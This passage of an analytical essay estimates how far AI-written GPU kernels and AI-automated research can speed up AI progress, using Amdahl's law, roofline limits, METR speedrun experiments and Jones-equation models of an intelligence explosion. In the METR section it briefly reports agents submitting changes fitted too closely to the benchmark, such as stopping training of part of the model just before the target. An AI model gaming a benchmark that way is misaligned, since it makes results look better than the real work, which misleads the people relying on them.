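|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (AlphaEvolve's gain) | 4.0 days | 3.3 days | 2.0 days |
| 1.057 (the same kernel made infinitely fast) | 22 days | 18 days | 11 days |
| 2 (hypothetical) | 276 days | 230 days | 141 days |

Companies also buy more chips every year, so each gain would be worth fewer days than this if measured against the growth of total effective compute.

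The conversion assumes that the company keeps its schedule and uses the compute it saves to train a bigger model. It could instead train the same model and finish early. On a 100-day run, AlphaEvolve's gain would save one day and a twofold speed-up would save 50.

A twofold speed-up of the whole run would bring forward five to nine months of algorithmic progress, but only once. Progress would then continue from a higher level at the same pace as before, unless the better model also made research faster. To double the pace through kernels alone, at g = 3, a company would have to find another threefold gain every year. That would take about 110 separate 1% gains a year, or one every 3.3 days.

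### How ten gains combine

It is fair to object that AlphaEvolve's 1% came from a single kernel. A training run uses many, and AI agents can work on all of them at once. Amdahl's law extends easily to this case. If kernel i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and becomes sᵢ times faster, then:

share of time saved = the sum of fᵢ × (1 − 1/sᵢ) over all the kernels

Suppose that agents repeat AlphaEvolve's success on ten different kernels, each of which takes 5.35% of the training run's time and becomes 1.23 times as fast. Each speedup saves 1% of the original time, so the run takes 90% as long and is 1.11 times as fast. If progress is threefold a year, that gain equals about 35 days of progress.

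The total is smaller if the gains overlap. If all ten apply to the same kernel, the kernel becomes 1.23¹⁰ or 7.9 times faster, but the run only 1.05 times faster. The first improvement saves 1% of the original time and the tenth saves 0.16%, because by then the kernel takes very little time. If the ten are alternative ways to remove the same inefficiency, such as ten different rules for choosing the tile size, the company can use only the best of them.

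| Ten gains of 23% | Time left | Speed-up of the run | Days of progress (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ten separate kernels | 90.0% | 1.11 | 35 |
| In succession on one kernel | 95.3% | 1.05 | 16 |
| As ten alternatives for one kernel | 99.0% | 1.01 | 3 |

Partial overlap between gains is probably common. For example, one agent might halve the time of a normalisation kernel that takes 4% of the run, while another merges that kernel into its neighbour and removes the whole 4%. The separate gains add up to 6%, but applying both changes saves only 4%.

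Optimised kernels can also fail when combined. Oliaro and colleagues found that 37% of the agents' winning kernels for whole layers stopped working properly when combined with the same agents' kernels for smaller operations. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Agents could avoid some of these failures by rewriting the layer kernels on top of smaller kernels that were already fixed in place, which produced 80 correct winners instead of 45.

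Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much time faster kernels could save across a whole training run, using the 14-billion-parameter model that they profiled. They counted only the smaller operations, which took 16.1% of the training time, as open to improvement, and projected a realistic saving of 2.39% of the total. Even this looks too high, because it matches the success rate and median speed-up that they measured on kernels for recommender systems (41.7% and 1.552 times). The same calculation with their results for general operations (39.3% and 1.235 times) gives a saving of 1.2%.

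However, they assumed that no one could improve the kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, and AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup is a direct counterexample. If agents could make that 64.4% of the run 23% faster, the whole run would be 1.14 times as fast, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at g = 3.

That is probably optimistic. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels written by Google's AI agents for TPUs with versions that experts had tuned by hand. On plain matrix multiplication, the agents and the experts both beat the standard compiler by only 3%. On six variants of attention, the agents' best kernels were faster than the experts' on three and slower on three. The agents' kernel was 2.8 times as fast on one variant, but 4% slower on standard FlashAttention. Some kernels still have room for large gains, but the most heavily used operations seem to have the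 least left.

### Inference, experiments and engineers' time

A kernel that speeds up the final training run may speed up experiments and inference too. If final runs take 10% of a company's research and development compute, a 1% saving on those runs alone frees only 0.1% of that compute. The same saving across all research and development would free 1%, which the company could use for more experiments.

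But if training, experiments and inference each need 1% less compute, the company's total compute goes 1% further, not 3%. Using a kernel more widely makes it more likely that the whole company gets the full gain, but doesn't increase that gain.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. The AlphaEvolve white paper says the system replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, although the announcement says weeks rather than months. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and a cut in development time from weeks to hours. Neither comparison comes from a controlled trial, but both companies know roughly how long such work used to take.

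Faster development shortens a company's wait for good kernels when it gets a new chip or changes its model design. Suppose that tuned kernels would make its training 1.2 times as fast, but experts need three months to write them. During those months the company loses about 17% of its potential training output, or 4% averaged over a year. Agents that did the work in a few days would recover nearly all of that loss, about four times AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini, even if their kernels were no better than the experts'.

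AI-driven kernel optimisation could also change which ideas researchers try. A new model design often looks slow at first because nobody has written good kernels for it, so researchers may drop it before learning whether it works. Wang and colleagues' agents wrote kernels for Gated DeltaNet, a component of the Qwen3-Next model, and made its combined forward and backward passes 4.7 times faster than the standard JAX version (JAX is Google's counterpart to PyTorch). Amdahl's law still limits how much this speeds up a complete model. But a researcher with such kernels could give an unfamiliar design a fair test within days, and if the design needed half as much training compute, that saving would matter far more than the faster kernels.

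## How far kernel gains can go

No kernel can run faster than its chip can do arithmetic and move data, however good AI systems become at writing kernels. Engineers can calculate this limit before writing a kernel, so they can estimate how much improvement is still possible. For most other ways of improving AI, nobody knows the limit.

### The roofline model

The standard way to calculate the limit is the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009. It describes a chip by its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which data moves to and from main memory. It describes a kernel by the number of operations it does for each byte it moves:

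attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The hardware limit in SOL-ExecBench comes from the same calculation, expressed as a running time instead of a speed.

NVIDIA's B300, a current training chip, has a peak rate of 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth gives about 281 operations per byte. A kernel that does more operations per byte than this is compute-bound, meaning arithmetic limits its speed, while one that does fewer is memory-bound, meaning memory bandwidth limits it.

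Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. If the kernel reads each input once and writes the answer once, it moves about 400 million bytes. The arithmetic then takes at least 489 microseconds and the data movement at least 50. The chip can do both at once, so the limit is 489 microseconds. Many other kernels are memory-bound:

| Operation on a B300, with 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Highest attainable share of peak |
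|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 2,731 | 100% |
| Multiply one such matrix by a single vector, as when generating text for one user | 1 | 0.4% |
| Add two such matrices | 0.17 | 0.06% |

Even if an AI system wrote a perfect kernel for adding matrices, the chip's arithmetic units would still be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

If a kernel runs at half its maximum possible speed, optimisation can at most double its speed, and the gains shrink as it approaches that limit. Suppose the kernel takes 100 microseconds, the minimum is 50, and each round of optimisation removes half of the avoidable time. Successive versions take 75, 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1 microseconds, which are speed-ups of 1.33, 1.20, 1.11 and 1.06 times over the version before.

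### The share of peak that training runs reach

A large training run uses thousands of chips, which have to exchange data. This adds another limit, the speed of the links between them.

In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After each step, the chips combine their gradients, which are the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters. A chip does about six operations per parameter for every token, but it sends about four bytes per parameter regardless of how many tokens it has processed. NVIDIA's B300 systems give each chip a network link of about 100 billion bytes per second. At that speed, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless each chip processes at least 15,000 tokens per step. If a company doubles the number of chips without increasing the total text per step, each chip gets half as many tokens,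 and the network may become the bottleneck. Faster kernels have a similar effect because they shorten the arithmetic but not the exchange.

Engineers can reduce this traffic by combining gradients within each server first, or by splitting the model across chips, though splitting causes its own delays. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts communication overhead at about 10–15% with 64 GPUs. If the model is split into four stages that pass work along like an assembly line, chips also sit idle for about 15–25% of the time while the line fills and empties.

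The usual measure of the result is model FLOPs utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that goes into training the model:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations the model needs per token / peak operations per second

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a memory-bound GPU can appear fully occupied even as its utilisation in this sense falls.

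The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* collects figures for training runs from 2019 to 2025. The table also includes the figure from the Beam report.

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
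| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| Beam, 2026 | B300s | 21% (18% including the slow periods after restarts) |

Utilisation hasn't risen steadily over these seven years, but this doesn't mean that the many skilled engineers working on it failed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares their work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in the same place. A company at 60% utilisation might buy more chips, fall to 40% because of the extra communication, and then need months of clever engineering to get back to 60%.

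A run at 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, unless someone changed the arithmetic or the number format. Beam's run could become 4.8 times as fast. Neither speedup is realistic, because every model has some memory-bound operations and the chips in every large run have to communicate. Going from 40% to 55%, the best figure in the table, would make a run 1.38 times as fast. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that speedup equals about three and a half months of algorithmic progress.

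### What raises the ceiling

New chips raise the limit, but they speed up some operations more than others. According to a summary of *FlashAttention-4*, a 2026 version of the attention kernel, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do 16-bit matrix arithmetic 2.25 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper. But the fast memory next to the arithmetic units moves no more data per clock cycle than before, and the units that calculate exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into weights, are no faster. In a typical design, the forward pass needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential. The exponentials took about half as long as the matrix arithmetic on Hopper, and they take about equally long on Blackwell. Doubling the matrix speed again would therefore bring little benefit unless engineers found a way around the exponentials.

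Each new generation of chips leaves the old kernels further from the limit, so kernel-writers always have work. But the new chips are what raise the limit, and a company has to buy them.

Lower numerical precision also raises the limit on kernel speed. An 8-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 16-bit one, and recent NVIDIA chips can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but the actual gain is often smaller. Modal (2026), a cloud-computing company, added 8-bit inputs to an attention kernel and raised its speed from 1,569 to 1,818 trillion operations per second, a speed-up of 1.16. A likely reason is that 8-bit inputs don't make the exponentials any faster to compute.

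Lower precision also makes utilisation figures harder to compare. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training with 4-bit numbers against the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilisation can exceed 100%. The figure for Llama 4 also uses the 16-bit peak. If that run used 8-bit numbers throughout, it reached only about 20% of the chips' 8-bit peak. From 4 bits, developers can halve precision only twice before reaching 1 bit, and each halving adds rounding error that may make the trained model worse.

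Fusion can raise the speed limit for a sequence of operations by removing trips to main memory, though it doesn't raise the chip's peak speed. If a model applies five simple functions in turn to every entry of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, five separate kernels need at least 168 microseconds in total to read and write the matrix. A fused kernel needs at least 34, so it can be five times as fast. The gain is smaller when a single such function follows a matrix multiplication, where fusing the two saves 34 microseconds out of 523, a speed-up of 1.07. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026), who works on the Triton compiler at Meta, describes start-ups that now build "megakernels", which merge much larger parts of a model. Merging can go no further once the whole model runs in one kernel.

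Changing the model's design can raise the ceiling further. Byrnes cites several redesigns of attention that reduce the memory needed for long texts. He writes that with the original design, utilisation on long texts would fall almost to zero. But a redesigned model is a different model, so researchers have to check that it learns as well as the original. This makes the redesign a change of algorithm, and algorithms have a very different record from kernels.

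### How much more algorithms have gained

Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. That figure includes gains from faster execution as well as from better algorithms. In an April analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) cites estimates from two researchers. Parker Whitfill's estimate is 707-fold, which holds the hardware fixed but counts throughput gains, such as those from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. Hans Gundlach's is lower, at about 75-fold.

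The two estimates differ less about algorithms than these totals suggest. Both researchers find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. If each total is that gain multiplied by everything else, Whitfill's leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster execution, and Gundlach's leaves about 2 to 3. Algorithms therefore contributed more than faster execution in both estimates, but only slightly more in Whitfill's.

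Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, separates the gains from faster execution from those due to fewer operations. For 2019 to 2024, he compares the original cost of training GPT-2 with the cost of a later replication. Allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for faster execution, though he warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. For 2024 to 2026, he uses the speedrun, where the hardware stayed the same and training time fell from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speed-up. Faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1, and nearly all the rest came from fewer operations.

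The speedrun result is more relevant to AI companies because its starting code, like theirs, already had fused kernels and FlashAttention. However, Gundlach had AI models estimate how many operations each record needed, and some of the algorithmic gains work only on very small models.

Training costs have fallen similarly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that he can now beat its score for about $73, a 600-fold reduction (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, hardware-specific optimisation 2.5 and better data 8. He says he has never trained a language model, so the split is only illustrative.

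Companies still have good reason to work on kernels. Gundlach argues that faster attention and better ways of dividing work between chips mostly let companies train models that would otherwise be impractically large. That benefit doesn't appear when people keep retraining a GPT-2-sized model.

### Fewer operations on paper

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, so a method that needed far fewer operations might allow much larger gains. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI systems found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, as *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes. OpenAI published the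 method in October, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote out an explicit algorithm later that month in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier, 2026).

When n is 8,192, n³ is about 550 billion and n^2.25 is about 640 million, which is 861 times smaller. But an exponent only describes how the number of multiplications grows as matrices get larger. The actual number is a constant multiplied by n^2.25, and the constant may be enormous. If it were a million, the new method would need fewer multiplications than the textbook one only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. Storing a single matrix of that size would take 20 million gigabytes.

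Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". In *What AI math is like* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies the word to most recent AI discoveries of this kind.

Even with a constant of 1, the speed-up would be far below 861, because the kernel would still have to move the data. On a B300, reading two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and writing the answer takes 50 microseconds, and the textbook method's arithmetic takes 489. If the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be only 9.7 times as fast.

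Strassen's much simpler method already has this problem. It cuts each matrix into four blocks and replaces eight block multiplications with seven, which saves up to 61 microseconds in this example, but it needs 18 block additions. Run as separate kernels, those additions would take at least 226 microseconds, making the method slower overall. It would become faster at about 30,000 rows. Fusing the additions with the multiplications would lower that threshold but complicate the kernel.

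Rounding is a further obstacle. Fast methods add and subtract many entries before multiplying, and rely on unwanted terms cancelling out later. These terms cancel perfectly when the numbers are exact, but with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers each step rounds its result, so some error remains. A company using these methods might have to go back to wider numbers and lose the speed it had gained from narrow ones.

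The November proof also limits the possible gains. It shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For matrices with 8,192 rows, that is about 320 million, or roughly 1/1,700 of the number the textbook method uses. No AI system can do better, however capable it is. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, which the proof rules out. The bound does not cover approximate answers or matrices with a special structure, such as many zeros, so a different model design could still avoid some of the work.

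OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, matter even less for training, because most language models don't use it. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n operations. OpenAI announced a first improvement in October, which *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls faster in "some VERY theoretical sense". In November OpenAI released a proof, also formalised in Lean, that the minimum grows roughly as n × √(log n). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) calculates that even with a million samples the saving would be at most four- or fivefold, because the ratio between the two methods is √(log n), and log n is then only about 20. That ignores constants and memory traffic, and OpenAI's paper contains no implementation. Maier does not expect either result to change practical computing.

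These discoveries are still good evidence of mathematical ability. An AI system that can settle a question open since 1969 may also be able to find better training algorithms, which don't need matrices with 100 million rows to be useful.

### The apple-picking model

How much further agents can push training code depends on what kinds of improvement are left. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, two researchers at METR, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents pick faster, but they can reach only the lower part of the tree, which holds a share λ of the apples. Each picker finds the remaining apples within reach at a constant rate, r_H for humans and r_A for agents. If a company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, then:

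share of apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Spending on agents affects only the first term, so agents can never pick more than a share λ of the apples. In this invented example, agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (λ = 0.4, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10 per million dollars).

| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
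|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $200,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $500,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $1,000,000 | 40% | 63% |

Agents look far better than people on a small budget but much worse on a large one. The company should switch from agents to people well before the two columns meet, after spending about $180,000 in this example. At that point, it would find as much by spending the next dollar on people as on agents.

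The model explains why a company can't double its gain by running a good agent twice. The second run searches branches that the first has already cleared. A new AI model with a longer reach brings another batch of improvements, and then progress returns to its old rate. Agents could sustain their own progress only if each batch extended the next AI model's reach far enough for it to find a batch at least as large.

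Several of the model's assumptions are debatable. The tree never grows in the model, although in practice a new idea from a person often creates easy follow-up work for agents. The model also leaves out people who use AI as an assistant and the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and Shetty haven't measured the agents' reach precisely. As of March 2026, they put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

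Some evidence supports the general pattern. In one experiment, Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to small-model training code over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. In its speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but needed new ideas from people to keep improving.

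The official speedrun records are less clear. METR's April analysis found that all four records credited to AI systems were fairly shallow, but so were many recent human records. Four AI records are too few to show whether they differ from human ones.

### What another 1% costs

In July, METR (2026) tested the pattern by comparing what agents and humans achieve on the same budget. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

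METR first estimated the labour cost of each 1% improvement in the speedrun. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken them about 142 hours. Those records added up to a 9.8% improvement, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate from the code how long every record took, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six records. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

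Each 1% improvement in the speedrun cost around $200 until about the 19th record, at the start of 2025. Most of those records used techniques that other researchers had already paid to develop. After that, contributors increasingly had to invent their own, and the cost rose to about $2,500. It stayed there while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The cost can stay flat in the speedrun because contributors can change the algorithm, but for a kernel with a fixed hardware limit, each 1% must eventually become harder to find.

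METR then gave six AI models the 78th record, which trained in 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days with access to 32 H100 GPUs. When METR timed the solutions again to rule out lucky measurements, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, GPT-5.5 had gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would have produced a 4% gain.

The four models that made progress had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

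| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their GPUs inefficiently. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs for all their records. A more efficient set-up would reach the same gains for less money, but METR doubts it would find larger ones.

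The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which saved about 0.4%. He rejected others as too closely fitted to the benchmark, such as one that stopped training part of the model just before it reached the target. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than people's contributions.

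Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July. If the apple-picking model is right, each new release should find improvements that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed, and then stall in the same way.

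## When one gain produces the next

The apple-picking model leaves out how much one batch of improvements helps AI find the next. Economists have a standard equation for this kind of feedback, and there is now a rough estimate of its parameters for AI. On that estimate, each gain in efficiency leads to another a little over half its size, so the total gain approaches a fixed limit.

### The Jones equation

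The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a model of how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute. Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

increase in A per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Each exponent is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If λ is 0.5, 1% more research effort speeds up discovery by about 0.5%, and doubling the effort speeds it up by a factor of 1.41.

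λ is usually below 1 because of duplicated effort. When many people work on a problem at once, some of them test the same idea without knowing it, and some work can't be split up at all. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call this fishing out, since people catch the easiest fish first. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time efficiency quadruples. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that steady growth takes ever more research, which suggests that β is positive. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and progress would accelerate even without AI.

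How much more depends on the ratio of the two exponents. Growth stays steady when the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β, which requires:

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ / β

This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can estimate it from historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, which helps because both are hard to measure.

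### When AI does all the research

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls towards zero as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, the growth rate keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

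In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

| | Papers needed for successive doublings | AI researchers at work | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
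| Fading | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Self-sustaining | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, including the one that accelerates. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded in a November 2026 analysis that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it rules one out only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

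If the bottom row continued forever, the doubling times would add up to eight months, and efficiency would be infinite by then. This can't happen in practice because software has limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth would also need the time for each round to shrink rapidly towards zero.

On the other hand, progress can still be very fast while it is slowing down. Forethought considers a case where AI has just automated all AI research and software capacity doubles in a month. With a return to research of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so successive doublings take roughly 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Capacity still grows about 30-fold in less than a year. A fast takeoff could therefore happen without self-sustaining acceleration, if full automation sped up research enough at the start. The kernel gains that companies have published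 are far too small to provide that initial speed-up.

### The condition for partial automation

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by only s%, where s is less than 1. The growth rate is then A^(λs − β), which rises with A only if (λ/β) × s is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues split s into two steps. A more efficient algorithm produces a more capable model on the same chips, and the more capable model adds to research effort. This gives a condition with three factors:

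loop gain = return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability

Progress accelerates by itself only if the loop gain exceeds 1. They estimate the factors as follows.

To estimate the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

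The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses Epoch AI's data on ECI scores and training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.72 (one natural log unit). If better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

The remaining factor, how much each ECI point raises research effort, is the hardest to measure. It must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

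They put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold rise is ln(4)/16, or 8.7% per point. The loop gain is therefore:

1 × 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56

The uplift would have had to be about twelvefold to reach a loop gain of 1 over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently sustaining its own acceleration, but they think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

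### How much the estimate could change

They call this a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the conclusion. The return to research depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that growth for large models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table keeps their other numbers fixed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop gain at 8.7% per point |
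|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

A tenfold gain is already enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort lowers the return, unless efficiency growth has sped up by as much.

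The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because the survey asked about their own productivity, while research also needs chips. If the true uplift was twofold, the loop gain was only 0.28. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If all the uplift had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 17%, which is above the threshold.

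There is a second way to estimate this factor, and it gives a lower answer. Work from 2023 on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. Those researchers are only part of what a company spends on research. If companies spend their money efficiently, then:

rise in research effort per ECI point = (15% to 30%) × inference's share of research spending

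If inference took 10% of research spending, each point would add only 1.5–3%, and the loop gain would be between 0.10 and 0.20. For each point to add 15%, inference would have to take at least half of research spending. No company has published this share, though OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding inference means that coding inference began at 1% of research compute or less. This method suggests that 9% is on the high side, but the original trade-off estimates are old and come from other kinds of tasks, so I would not treat it as more reliable than the survey.

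The 6.5 has a weakness too. It assumes that better algorithms can replace extra chips, but some algorithms help only in very large models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives two examples, the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

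capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips, so the response of capability to better algorithms falls from its measured value to zero. The real drop is probably smaller. Researchers have developed algorithms for large models partly because companies kept buying more chips, and if the supply stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.

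### Why other estimates differ so widely

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, whereas a loop with a gain of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on the same model, so the disagreement is about the numbers, not the condition for a self-sustaining loop. His range happens to match the result of the second method above with an inference share of 10%.

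He also argues, in Smith's summary, that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process and that overall progress shows no sign of acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he argues, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Both could be right, because Naam is describing how strong the loop is now, while Patel is predicting that one of its factors will rise sharply.

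The more explosive estimates come from models that begin after AI has automated all AI research. Forethought relies mainly on an estimate of 1.4 for the return to research, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from a study of image recognition. Central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add a third exponent, α, because research needs chips as well as thought. Their condition for acceleration is λα/β > 1. They put λα/β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and so give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

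Their figures can be compared with the calibration above by separating the return to research from the response of research effort:

| | Return to research | Rise in research effort from 1% more efficiency | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, current AI | 1 | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| The same return, with research fully automated | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden, median | 1.2, allowing for limited chips | 1% | 1.2 |
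| Forethought, from image recognition | 1.4 | 1% | 1.4 |

More than half of the gap between 0.56 and 1.4 comes from assuming full automation, and the rest from assuming a higher return. Both assumptions are open to challenge. The 1% in the third column is true by definition, because these models count software as having doubled when AI's total cognitive output doubles. But the historical evidence on the return is mostly about the compute needed to train a model, rather than total cognitive output. The image-recognition study also measured research effort by the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from researchers having more chips, the study overstated what extra researchers alone can achieve.

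Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress after full automation, which they expect to make it about eight times faster at once, with a range of 2 to 32. At their median return of 1.2, each doubling of software then takes at least 89% as long as the one before, so early on most of the extra speed would come from the initial jump. The return falls as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten away. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They assume no new chips, which makes these figures conservative in one respect, but they describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

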